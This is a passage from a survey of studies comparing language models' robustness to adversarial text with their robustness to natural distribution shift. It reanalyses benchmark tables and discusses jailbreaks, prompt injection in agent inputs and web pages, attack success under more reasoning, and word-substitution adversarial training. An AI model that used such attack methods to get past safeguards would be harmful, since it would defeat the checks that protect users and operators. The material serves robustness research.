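The ChatGPT study tested ten models on two adversarial benchmarks (AdvGLUE and ANLI's third round) and the two newer datasets, Flipkart and DDXPlus. The table orders the models by their average error rate on the five AdvGLUE tasks. Scores on Flipkart and DDXPlus are F1, which combines how often a model's labels are correct with the share of each label's items it finds.

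| Model | AdvGLUE error | ANLI error | Flipkart F1 | DDXPlus F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29.9 | 55.3 | 60.6 | 20.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 42.0 | 68.8 | 57.5 | 18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 43.5 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| Flan-T5-L | 51.0 | 68.6 | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 54.1 | 70.0 | 39.4 | 12.3 |
| OPT-66B | 54.5 | 58.3 | 44.5 | 0.3 |
| DeBERTa-L | 55.6 | 69.3 | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| BART-L | 57.3 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 5.3 |
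| GPT-J-6B | 57.6 | 66.5 | 28.0 | 2.4 |
| BLOOM | 57.6 | 66.5 | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| *Random guessing* | 53.3 | 66.7 | 20.0 | 4.0 |

To correlate the rankings, count a low error rate as good and give tied models the average of the ranks they share. For AdvGLUE and Flipkart, the squared rank differences add up to 75.5, so:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 75.5}{10 \times 99} = 0.54$$

The other pairs follow in the same way. The last two columns repeat the calculation with some models left out, for reasons explained below.

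| Pair of tests | All ten models | Without BLOOM | Without DeBERTa and BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE and Flipkart | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| AdvGLUE and DDXPlus | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| AdvGLUE and ANLI | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Flipkart and DDXPlus | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

AdvGLUE results correlate more strongly with results on medical diagnosis than with results on ANLI, the other adversarial test. This is only weak evidence that the labels "adversarial" and "natural" are a poor guide to which tests agree, because most of the models were guessing on ANLI. Guessing on its 1,200 items would usually give an error rate between 64% and 69.4%. Only ChatGPT, BART, OPT-66B and text-davinci-003 did better than that, so the order of the other six is mostly luck.

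AdvGLUE has the same problem in a milder form. Six of the ten models have average error rates above the 53.3% expected from guessing. These six averages are all within 3.5 points of one another, and each has a standard error of about two points.

GPT-J and BLOOM have identical scores on seven of the eight datasets, including 59.0% on QQP and 73.6% on MNLI. BLOOM has nearly 30 times as many parameters, so the two are very unlikely to have matched by working out each answer. They probably gave one constant answer throughout each test. Flan-T5 matches both on QQP, QNLI and RTE, which suggests it did the same there. GPT-J and BLOOM are effectively one model counted twice, and they tie for last on both AdvGLUE and Flipkart, which raises the correlation between AdvGLUE and Flipkart scores. The correlation falls from 0.54 to 0.37 without BLOOM, and to 0.10 without either model.

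DeBERTa and BART weaken the correlation, ranking seventh and eighth on AdvGLUE but joint first and fourth on Flipkart. For these two models, Wang and colleagues used versions already fine-tuned on natural language inference instead of the usual prompting. These versions could only choose among the permitted labels, whereas the text generators could write anything. Wang and colleagues note that this may have put the generators at a disadvantage. Among the eight models given ordinary prompts, the correlation between AdvGLUE and Flipkart is 0.90, or 0.86 without BLOOM.

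That figure fits this section's question better because it covers only prompted models, but it comes from a choice made after seeing the scores. The result can range from 0.10 to 0.90 depending on two or three models, so it is not a reliable estimate. The Flipkart ranking is also uncertain because the top six models are within 3.3 points of one another on 331 reviews.

The correlation of 0.88 with DDXPlus is steadier. It depends mostly on ChatGPT and the two text-davinci models, which take the top three places on both tests. Their order within the top three on DDXPlus isn't meaningful, since they differ by only 1.3 points on 100 patients. If the tests were unrelated, the same three models would lead both only one time in 120. But all three come from OpenAI, and they may have been the most capable models in the group. The study gives no scores on unaltered GLUE text, so we can't check whether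 AdvGLUE measures anything beyond ordinary accuracy.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*DecodingTrust* concentrates on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and tests each more thoroughly than the ChatGPT study tested its ten models. An appendix covers open models such as Llama 2 and Alpaca. The paper also reports both GPT models' scores on the original GLUE items that AdvGLUE alters. For the restyled reviews, the table gives results for the stronger of two degrees of rewriting.

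| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered GLUE items | 79.1 | 87.6 | 8.5 |
| AdvGLUE | 67.4 | 78.2 | 10.8 |
| AdvGLUE++, built against Alpaca | 49.2 | 55.6 | 6.4 |
| AdvGLUE++, built against Vicuna | 50.4 | 59.0 | 8.6 |
| AdvGLUE++, built against StableVicuna | 59.7 | 63.3 | 3.6 |
| Unaltered SST-2 reviews | 88.7 | 94.4 | 5.7 |
| Reviews with typos and extra spaces | 87.4 | 93.8 | 6.4 |
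| Reviews rewritten as tweets | 81.0 | 90.6 | 9.6 |
| Reviews in Shakespearean style | 64.6 | 83.1 | 18.6 |
| Reviews in biblical style | 63.1 | 83.1 | 20.1 |
| Reviews as romantic poetry | 69.3 | 85.8 | 16.5 |

GPT-4 is ahead on every test, so the rankings agree, but two unrelated tests would rank two models the same way half the time. The size of the lead is more informative. GPT-4 leads by 5.7 points on ordinary reviews and about 20 points on biblical ones, so it handles unusual style much better than its ordinary lead suggests. Its lead hardly grows under attack, at 8.5 points on unaltered GLUE items and between 3.6 and 10.8 points on the adversarial versions.

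AdvGLUE++ uses AdvGLUE's five word-level attacks to alter text so that it fools three newer surrogate models, all text generators derived from Meta's LLaMA. GPT-4 scores 15 to 23 points lower on these sets than on AdvGLUE. Its good AdvGLUE score is therefore partly due to that benchmark's older surrogates, BERT and RoBERTa. On AdvGLUE's paraphrase task, QQP, GPT-4 scored 92.2%, slightly above its 91.9% on the unaltered questions. On the QQP questions altered to fool Alpaca, it scored 23.1%.

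A score of 23% is far below chance on a task with two possible answers, and GPT-3.5 scored almost the same, at 24.6%. Perhaps both models share a weakness with Alpaca, or some edits may have changed what the questions meant, so that correct answers were marked wrong. AdvGLUE's annotators rejected more than half of the word-level examples that reached them, so invalid labels are a concern with attacks of this type.

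The choice of prompt made little difference to GPT-4. A warning that an adversary might have added typos or replaced words, with an instruction to ignore such changes, raised its AdvGLUE accuracy only from 78.2% to 78.4%. With the same warning, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.1%, and its share of answers outside the permitted options rose from 2.1% to 9.8%. It often replied that a sentence was jumbled or unclear. GPT-4 sometimes called a review "neutral", which the task didn't allow. These replies count as errors, although a person might find them sensible.

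For the news test, Wang and colleagues used 855 multiple-choice questions from 2020 and 263 from early 2023, after both models' training. Here the ranking depends on how one scores a refusal:

| Questions from 2023 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 35.7% | 72.6% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 44.5% | 20.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 69.2% | 73.6% |

GPT-4 has much lower ordinary accuracy than GPT-3.5, which would reverse their AdvGLUE ranking. Wang and colleagues instead count GPT-4 as more robust, because they think a model that can't know the answer should say so. GPT-4 is slightly more accurate when only answered questions are counted, but it answered only about 72, too few for a four-point gap to mean much. Researchers therefore have to decide how to score prompted models' refusals before calculating any correlation, a decision they don't face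 with fine-tuned classifiers that must choose a label.

### Two prompting defences on three models

Does a change that helps a prompted model with one kind of test also help it with the other? Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tried this on three openly available models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B. (This is a different team from the one behind GLUE-X.)

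They used two defences that change the prompt but not the model's weights. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which other researchers designed for adversarial inputs, the model inspects the text for suspicious parts, rewrites it, checks the rewrite, and then answers. In-context rewriting (ICR), designed for natural shift, gives the model example texts and asks it to rewrite the input in a similar way. The same model then answers the rewritten version.

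They ran each model with no defence, with AHP and with ICR on four tests. Flipkart and DDXPlus stood for natural shift. AdvGLUE++ was one adversarial test, and the other was PromptRobust, which alters the instruction and leaves the review alone, for example by replacing "emotion" with "sentiment". Without any defence, accuracy was:

| Model | PromptRobust | AdvGLUE++ | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
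| Llama-2-7B | 70.7 | 44.1 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.4 | 50.0 | 75.7 | 21.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 80.2 | 49.6 | 80.7 | 37.0 |

The models rank in the same order on three of the tests. On AdvGLUE++ the top two swap places, but they are only 0.4 points apart. The rankings for the two kinds of robustness are therefore almost the same, though two unrelated tests would put three models in the same order one time in six by chance.

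For each model separately, Yang and colleagues asked whether the defence with the best adversarial score also had the best natural-shift score. They rescaled the accuracies on each test so that the worst defence scored 0 and the best scored 1, plotted adversarial scores against natural-shift scores, and fitted a straight line. They report the slope of this line as the correlation. It was neutral for Llama-2-7B, negative for Llama-2-13B and positive for Mixtral.

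A slope has the same sign as a correlation but usually a different size, and swapping the axes changes the slope. The rescaling is a bigger problem. Across treatments, Llama-2-13B's scores ranged from 16.0% to 21.8% on DDXPlus and from 58.3% to 80.9% on PromptRobust. Rescaling makes both ranges run from 0 to 1, so a 5.8-point difference on DDXPlus counts as much as a 22.6-point difference on PromptRobust.

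The original accuracies are easier to interpret. This table shows how far each defence moved them, in points. (For natural shift, the researchers also tried a version of AHP with different instructions, which isn't included because they didn't run it on the adversarial tests.)

| Model and defence | PromptRobust | AdvGLUE++ | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, AHP | -9.2 | +1.2 | +6.0 | -0.5 |
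| Llama-2-7B, ICR | -0.4 | +7.6 | -4.0 | +46.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, AHP | -19.1 | -7.2 | +4.8 | -1.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, ICR | +3.5 | -1.2 | -0.5 | -5.0 |
| Mixtral, AHP | +5.3 | -1.2 | +4.0 | +6.6 |
| Mixtral, ICR | -11.0 | +5.8 | +4.3 | +4.0 |

Each row allows four comparisons between an adversarial test and a natural-shift test, or 24 in all. The two scores moved in the same direction in 12 of them, as often as expected by chance. But the two adversarial scores moved together in only one of the six rows, and the two natural-shift scores in three. With so little agreement even between the adversarial tests, these data can't show whether adversarial and natural-shift robustness improve together. PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++ may disagree because the first alters the instruction and the second alters the text.

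The rise of 46 points is probably a misprint. The paper's table gives ICR an accuracy of 0.600 for Llama-2-7B on DDXPlus but a recall of 0.160, and accuracy and recall match in nearly every other result on these two datasets. If the accuracy were 0.160, the gain would be two points. The error would also distort the slope, because the undefended model's 0.140 rescales to 0.16 when the best score is 0.600 but to 0.82 when it is 0.160. The undefended Llama-2-7B's Flipkart results have a similar mismatch, with an accuracy of 0.713 and a recall of 0.813. If the higher figure were right, this model would rank first on Flipkart instead of last, but its F1 score is the lowest of the three, which suggests that 0.713 is correct.

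Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one result, AHP's failure on PromptRobust with Llama-2-13B, strongly influenced the negative slope, and that they need more tests and models. They also noticed that, unless a review was plainly negative, the models tended to rewrite it in a more neutral or positive tone, which in a sentiment test changes the answer as well as the style.

### A comparison of 121 models

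In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 121 models through 46 tests of safety, security and privacy, far more models than any of the comparisons above included. Across models, adversarial robustness and what they call out-of-distribution robustness had a Pearson correlation of 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.83.

However, the second score comes entirely from *DecodingTrust*'s restyled film reviews, so it does not measure natural shift as defined here. The adversarial score is the average of AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, which both also contain altered reviews from the same set of 872 SST-2 sentences. Part of the correlation may therefore come from how well a model handles those sentences in any form. One of *DecodingTrust*'s style changes also consists of misspellings and extra spaces, much like the edits made by the attack program TextBugger.

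Deniz and colleagues also publish individual scores for 42 of the models, which makes it possible to see where the correlation comes from:

| Models included | Number | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, as published | 121 | 0.75 | not given |
| Models with scores in the extended results | 42 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| The same, without the two lowest | 40 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 by overall score | 20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

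(All figures except the first row are calculated from the published scores.)

The two lowest-scoring models are versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-14B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The Llama version scores 2.6% on the adversarial tests and 10.0% on the restyled reviews. Deniz and colleagues attribute this to brittleness caused by the training method. But guessing would get about half of the reviews right, so a score of 10% must have another cause. The models may have failed to give a usable answer, for instance because their reasoning ran past the limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per reply. Such a failure would lower both scores but would not be evidence about either kind of robustness.

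Among the top 20 models the correlation is still positive, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.10 to 0.78. Some of these models rank very differently on the two tests:

| Model | Adversarial score | Rank of 20 | Restyled reviews | Rank of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 | 1 | 91.6 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.2 | 2 | 89.1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.6 | 3 | 89.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.8 | 6 | 86.5 | 14 |
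| Grok 3 mini | 66.3 | 12.5 | 89.6 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.6 | 20 | 88.1 | 9 |

Someone who chose among these models by their scores on restyled text could pick Claude Haiku 4.5 over Qwen3.5-27B, even though its adversarial accuracy is eight points lower. Similarly, among weaker models, Llama-3.2-3B beats Llama-3.1-8B by 6.8 points on restyled reviews but scores 13 points lower on the adversarial tests.

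The paper uses "GPT-5" to mean GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" to mean Haiku 4.5 and "Gemini 3" to mean a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. These are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and the researchers last tested the proprietary models in November and December 2025. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

General ability could explain much of the correlation. Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between avoiding false statements and writing secure code, two skills with no obvious special connection. That is almost as high as the 0.75 between scores on adversarial and restyled text. The platform has no direct equivalent of in-distribution accuracy, which is needed to separate a specific link between the two kinds of robustness from the effect of general ability.

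Averages also hide more variation in adversarial robustness than in robustness to restyled text. Within each test, the typical gap between a model's best and worst categories was 35.8 points for adversarial robustness and 13.6 for restyled text. Two models with the same adversarial average could therefore have quite different weaknesses.

### Tests that no longer separate models

Good models are close to the ceiling on the restyled reviews. In *DecodingTrust*, the March 2023 GPT-4 averages 88.5% across all eleven versions, including the original sentences. The set in *aiXamine* is probably the same collection, because it has 9,592 items, which is eleven times 872. The best published score on it is 91.6%. If the two averages are comparable, the top score rose by about three points in nearly three years. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because a rewrite can lose the sentiment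 that the label describes.

The adversarial scores have barely risen either, although they are much further from 100%. GPT-4's average over AdvGLUE and the three AdvGLUE++ sets, weighted as in *aiXamine*, is about 69%. That would place it near the middle of the top 20 models, well above the later GPT-4o at 62.6%. The comparison is rough because *aiXamine* and *DecodingTrust* used different prompts and different parts of AdvGLUE. *aiXamine*'s AdvGLUE test has 576 items, the same total as the five development sets in the ChatGPT study, while *DecodingTrust* used the larger test set. If models have improved greatly in other respects but hardly at all on these tests, wrong labels in AdvGLUE++ could be holding the scores down.

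Gupta and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuned models already scored above 95% on Yelp and Amazon reviews, which serve as natural-shift tests of sentiment. Such tests are therefore a poor way to tell strong models apart, and a prompted model may also have seen the reviews before.

Contamination, where test items are in a model's training data, is harder to establish. AdvGLUE's development set has been public since 2021 and the *DecodingTrust* sets since 2023, so developers of later models could have collected both, labels included. None of the studies above checked for this. If some models saw more of the test items than others, memorised answers could raise those models' scores on both tests and produce a correlation unrelated to robustness. AdvGLUE's private test set gives some protection, but *aiXamine* appears to use the public set.

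The *aiXamine* results make it likely that good current models tend to do well on both old adversarial examples and restyled text. They don't show whether the same is true of new attacks and ordinary text from an unfamiliar source. Testing this would require a natural-shift suite of text written after every model's training ended, and adversarial examples whose labels people had checked.

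## Why the two scores move together or apart

The simplest explanation for a correlation is that general ability raises both scores. A model with a better grasp of grammar and a wider vocabulary should cope better with both misspelled film reviews and product reviews, even without training on either. Scores on different language tests tend to rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews older studies of this kind. In one, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. Another found three related factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), so "general ability" may be a loose name for several skills.

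### How closely adversarial scores follow ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far safety tests, including adversarial ones, follow general ability. Their method has three steps:

1. Test 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put all the scores on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models. This is each model's capabilities score, and it captured 70.8% of the variation.
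3. Calculate Spearman's rho between the capabilities score and each safety test, scored so that higher means safer.

The intervals in this table are approximate and come from applying the Fisher formula to the published correlations. Eight of the 26 models belong to one family, Qwen1.5, so the real uncertainty is greater.

| Test | rho with capabilities score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
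| AdvGLUE | 0.66 | 0.36 to 0.83 |
| Unaltered GLUE tasks | 0.62 | 0.30 to 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 | 0.09 to 0.72 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | -0.31 | -0.63 to 0.08 |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | -0.43 | -0.70 to -0.05 |
| Jailbreaks found by numerical search | -0.28 | -0.60 to 0.12 |

AdvGLUE scores correlate with general ability about as closely as scores on the unaltered GLUE tasks do. The altered text makes the tasks harder, but on average it does little to distinguish robust models from models that are only more capable generally. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models but now mostly measures overall performance.

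A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something it should refuse, such as help with a crime. Ren and colleagues contrast these "dynamic" attacks with static tests, but all three jailbreak sets reuse attacks across models. The negative correlations don't prove that more capable models are easier to jailbreak. Among 27 base models, which have had no chat training, the correlation was -0.66 even for harmful requests with no attack. A more capable model may just write more usable answers to harmful requests, which count as failures.

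The study has no natural-shift test for text. The nearest equivalent is the rho of 0.95 between GLUE and GLUE-X across 19 fine-tuned models. The study's only attack tailored to each model is on image classifiers, whose robustness had a correlation of -0.42 with ordinary accuracy. But nearly all of those classifiers had been trained to resist attacks, at many different strengths. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, note that methods for improving robustness often lower ordinary accuracy. The choice of classifiers could therefore have produced the negative correlation.

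A reader raised a similar objection to the language results in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post announcing the study. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have given them more safety training, so a correlation may reflect past development practices rather than the test itself. A co-author replied, agreeing that the correlations aren't causal and depend on which models are in the sample.

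A later study of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, shows how large this dependence can be. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of -0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, but 0.02 across 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

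Their published scores also allow a rough check of the jailbreak results on newer models. Across the 18 models, scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, have a rho of 0.29 with resistance to instructions planted in an agent's input and 0.12 with refusal to complete harmful tasks. Both correlations are weak, as in *Safetywashing*, but neither is negative.

### Pretraining and model size

If general ability fully explains both kinds of robustness, whatever makes models more able should raise both. Pretraining does seem to help with natural shift. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared 13 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and older models with little pretraining beyond their word vectors. They trained each model on text from one source and tested it on text from another, for example on short expert film reviews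 and then long amateur ones. When the task was to judge how similar two sentences are, the score of an older type of neural network fell by over 35% on the new source, while RoBERTa's rose slightly.

The scores of larger BERT and ALBERT models did not drop less under shift than those of smaller ones, though a larger model with the same drop can still score higher on the new source. RoBERTa did better than BERT-large, and one of the main differences between them is RoBERTa's larger pretraining dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues think that variety in the data matters and that quantity alone can't explain the results. BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens, whereas one of the less robust older methods was trained on about 840 billion.

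Pretraining does not help with every kind of difficult data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models on partly noisy data and found that the pretrained ones were less robust than the older designs.

Size is an even less reliable help against attacks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and ran a new search for a successful attack on each model and each input. They counted only items that the model had first got right. The results for Pythia, whose sizes range from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, differed by task:

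| Task | Accuracy without attack, smallest to largest | Effect of size on robustness to attack |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (is the review positive?) | 86% to 96% | attack success fell from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Spam (is the email spam?) | 98% to 99% | unreliable: a model over 50 times larger was easier to attack |
| WordLength (is the first word longer than the second?) | 88% to 96% | no visible benefit |

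On WordLength, accuracy rose by eight points with no gain in robustness, so general ability can't be all that determines whether a new attack succeeds. Results for Qwen2.5 were also inconsistent, with size helping somewhat on IMDB but not on Spam. Larger Qwen2.5 models were steadily better at refusing harmful requests under attack, but those versions had received safety training, and Howe and colleagues believe larger models learn from it more efficiently.

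Newer results are also mixed for questions altered without searching for changes that would defeat a particular model. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the names and numbers in mathematics problems. The larger GPT-OSS model lost less accuracy than the smaller one, but the Gemma-3 family showed the opposite trend. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that larger models were sometimes less robust than smaller ones to reworded programming requests.

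### More reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model can spend more or less computation on a problem before it answers. Varying that computation is a useful test of the common-cause explanation, because it changes how well a model performs without changing its weights. Zaremba and colleagues did this with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. One task was to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring planted text meant to make the model give another answer. Another was to answer a question from a web page that contained misleading instructions. In many settings, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

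More reasoning did not always make the model more robust. In some of the arithmetic tests, the attack at first succeeded more often as reasoning increased, perhaps because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. More reasoning also did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous, as with requests for information that has both harmless and harmful uses. Some attacks worked by making the model reason less.

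In a separate image test, more reasoning improved accuracy on both altered and unaltered pictures, as we would expect if the two had a common cause. But Zaremba and colleagues did not test ordinary text from a new source, so their results do not cover natural-shift robustness.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when an attacker could access the reasoning steps, more reasoning made the models consistently less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most in models that were already fairly robust. To explain this, it proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. If that is right, unfamiliar inputs make both adversarial and natural-shift tests harder, even though the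 tests are constructed differently.

### Four weaknesses and the tests they lower

**Spelling and tokenisation.** A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or word fragments. A common word like "terrible" may be a single token, but "terrib1e" breaks into several fragments that rarely occur together. A model that handles such fragments badly loses points mainly on AdvGLUE's typo attacks. It should lose much less on GLUE-X, where reviewers mostly spell words normally.

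Larger models are less sensitive to unusual spelling and tokenisation. *FLUKE* (2025) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems. Under spelling changes, its measure of lost robustness was 10% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for both larger ones. Under changes involving negation, it stayed high, at 22%, 17% and 18%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) kept the text the same but split it into unusual tokens. On multilingual mathematics problems, the loss was 21.1% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 16.2% for a 14-billion one, while both had ordinary accuracy of 44% to 45%. Sensitivity to tokenisation can therefore change with almost no change in ordinary accuracy on the same problems.

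A model that relies on a shortcut such as word overlap loses points on HANS, and therefore on GLUE-X, which includes HANS. It also loses points on any adversarial test whose writers discover the shortcut.

Other shortcuts come from the people who wrote the training data. If they often used "not" to write contradictions, a model that learned this pattern would wrongly label "The shop was not open" as contradicting "The shop was closed". Hendrycks and colleagues point out that text from another source is unlikely to contain the same accidental patterns, so the shortcut stops working there. Shortcuts can therefore lower both scores. They make the scores diverge only when the adversarial suite and the new source expose different shortcuts.

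Missing domain knowledge lowers natural-shift scores on sets such as ContractNLI and DDXPlus, but has little effect on AdvGLUE scores because AdvGLUE's altered sentences stay on the same subject as the originals. For example, suppose a contract says "The Recipient shall destroy all copies upon termination", and the model must decide whether the recipient may keep a copy after the agreement ends. It has to know that "shall" imposes a duty and that "termination" means the end of the agreement. A model that has seen few contracts could fail here and still be unaffected by typos in a film review.

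Small changes can also reduce accuracy more when the input is less familiar to the model. In *MGSM-Pro*, new names and numbers reduced accuracy more in languages with little training data, such as Twi, where the median loss was 12.1 points for open models and 13.5 for closed ones.

**Label conventions.** One dataset might label "Decent phone, but the battery could be better" as positive because the customer gave it four stars, while another might label the same sentence negative because it asks for an improvement. Inference datasets can also differ. If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar" and the hypothesis is "A man is asleep", the label is "contradiction" if both sentences describe the same man at the same moment, and "neutral" otherwise.

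A fine-tuned model learns the labeling convention of its training data and loses points on data labeled under a different one, even if it understands the text. This lowers scores on GLUE-X but not on AdvGLUE's altered sentences, which keep GLUE's own labels. It may also partly explain why annotators who learned the tasks from GLUE examples averaged only 81.3% on GLUE-X. A prompted model hasn't learned either convention, so it can lose points on both suites. GPT-4, for example, lost points on AdvGLUE when it called reviews "neutral".

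### Static tests and new attacks

A static test can overstate a model's robustness because its examples exploit the weaknesses of older models. A real attacker can look for the new model's weaknesses and try again after each failure. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a static test with one attempt per item would record an attack success rate of 2%. An attacker who makes fifty independent attempts would have a 1 - 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once.

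Zaremba and colleagues compared new and reused attacks on the same model. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. The researchers then tried the prompts that had worked at one level on the others.

| Reasoning level | Reused attacks that worked | Average attempts before a new attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
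| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

Between levels 2 and 4, the success rate of reused attacks fell by a third, but testers needed no more attempts to find a new attack that worked. A static test would have shown an improvement that made no difference to a determined attacker. Between levels 4 and 5, testers needed more attempts, but a static test would have missed most of that gain. With only 80 reused prompts per level, a difference of ten points could partly be chance, but the comparison shows that the two measures can move separately.

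Attack success rates also depend on how much effort the attacker makes. Howe and colleagues found that the rates rose smoothly as the attacker used more computing power. Ranking models by attack success rate is therefore fair only if each one faces the same effort.

Score inflation would not change a rank correlation if it raised every model's score equally. It probably doesn't, because models differ in how closely they resemble the surrogates. What a static suite measures may also change as it ages. In *Safetywashing*, the correlation with ability is highest for ANLI (2019), lower for AdvGLUE (2021) and lowest for AdvGLUE++ (2023). An adversarial test may gradually become an ordinary one as newer models replace those it originally targeted. But three suites with overlapping intervals can't establish this, and doubtful labels in AdvGLUE++ could also weaken its correlation with ability.

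### What would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about the correlation between the two scores:

| Explanation | Across all models | Among models of equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| General ability raises both scores | positive | about zero |
| Models differ in how much they rely on shortcuts that both tests expose | positive | positive |
| Unrelated weaknesses lower different tests | weaker, or none | about zero |
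| Ability does not reliably stop new attacks | weak or none, if the adversarial test uses new attacks | about zero |

General ability could explain most of the evidence from static suites. For example, the strong correlation between AdversarialQA and NewsQA disappeared once SQuAD scores were held constant. In the agent study, Wang and colleagues found a more specific link. After they adjusted for knowledge, refusal to complete harmful tasks still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. A strong link is unsurprising here because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests.

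The correlation of 0.75 in *aiXamine* may be too high for general ability alone to explain. If ability were all that the two scores shared, and affected both equally, each would have to correlate with ability at about 0.87 (the square root of 0.75). *Safetywashing* reports correlations with ability of only 0.66 for AdvGLUE and 0.46 for AdvGLUE++. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but it supports the suspicion that the reused SST-2 sentences raise the *aiXamine* correlation.

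General ability explains robustness to new attacks much less well. Accuracy rises without robustness in the WordLength results, and robustness rises without accuracy in the tokenisation results. Neither pattern should occur if a single ability controls both accuracy and robustness.

A direct test would score many models with similar ordinary accuracy separately on typos, word-overlap problems and ordinary text from several new sources. If shared shortcuts matter, models that do well on word-overlap problems should also do better on the new sources, while typo scores should predict little. If neither score predicts accuracy on the new sources among equally able models, general ability is enough to explain the overall correlation. Repeating the test with an equally extensive search for new attacks on each model would show whether the result depends on the age of the adversarial suite.

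## Whether training for one kind improves the other

An experiment can keep size, design and pretraining the same, unlike a comparison of finished models. A researcher fine-tunes one copy of a pretrained model in the usual way and another with a method meant to make it resist attacks, then tests both on text from a new source. Any difference between them must come from the method or the random seed. General ability could explain much of the correlation between finished models, but it can't explain this difference because both copies had the same pretraining.

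Experiments also need to measure accuracy on held-out text from the training source. If a training method raises that accuracy too, its gain on new sources may be unrelated to adversarial robustness.

The two prompting defences that Yang and colleagues tried did not change the models' weights. The language experiments that follow did, but they date from 2021 and used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which belong to an earlier generation of fine-tuned models.

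### How adversarial training works on text

Adversarial training looks for the change to an input that most increases the model's loss, then adjusts the model to lower its loss on the changed input. Researchers cannot add faint noise to a word, so they have adapted the method to text in two ways.

One is to add the noise after the model has turned each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in BERT-base). FreeLB and SMART, two methods from 2019 and 2020, both do this:

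1. Feed in a training example and calculate, for every number in its embeddings, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
2. Move the embeddings a short distance in the harmful direction, and repeat if needed, without exceeding a size limit.
3. Update the model's weights using the altered embeddings.

FreeLB trains the model to give the correct label for altered embeddings. SMART penalises the model when its answers for the altered and original embeddings differ. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to real words, so nobody can read them to check that the label still fits.

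The other way is to substitute real words, as Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, did with a method called A2T. It trains normally for one pass through the data. Before each of three further passes, it attacks training examples until it has enough successful ones to equal 20% of the dataset:

1. Rank the words in an example by how strongly the loss depends on their embeddings.
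2. Starting with the most important word, try near-synonyms from a precomputed list.
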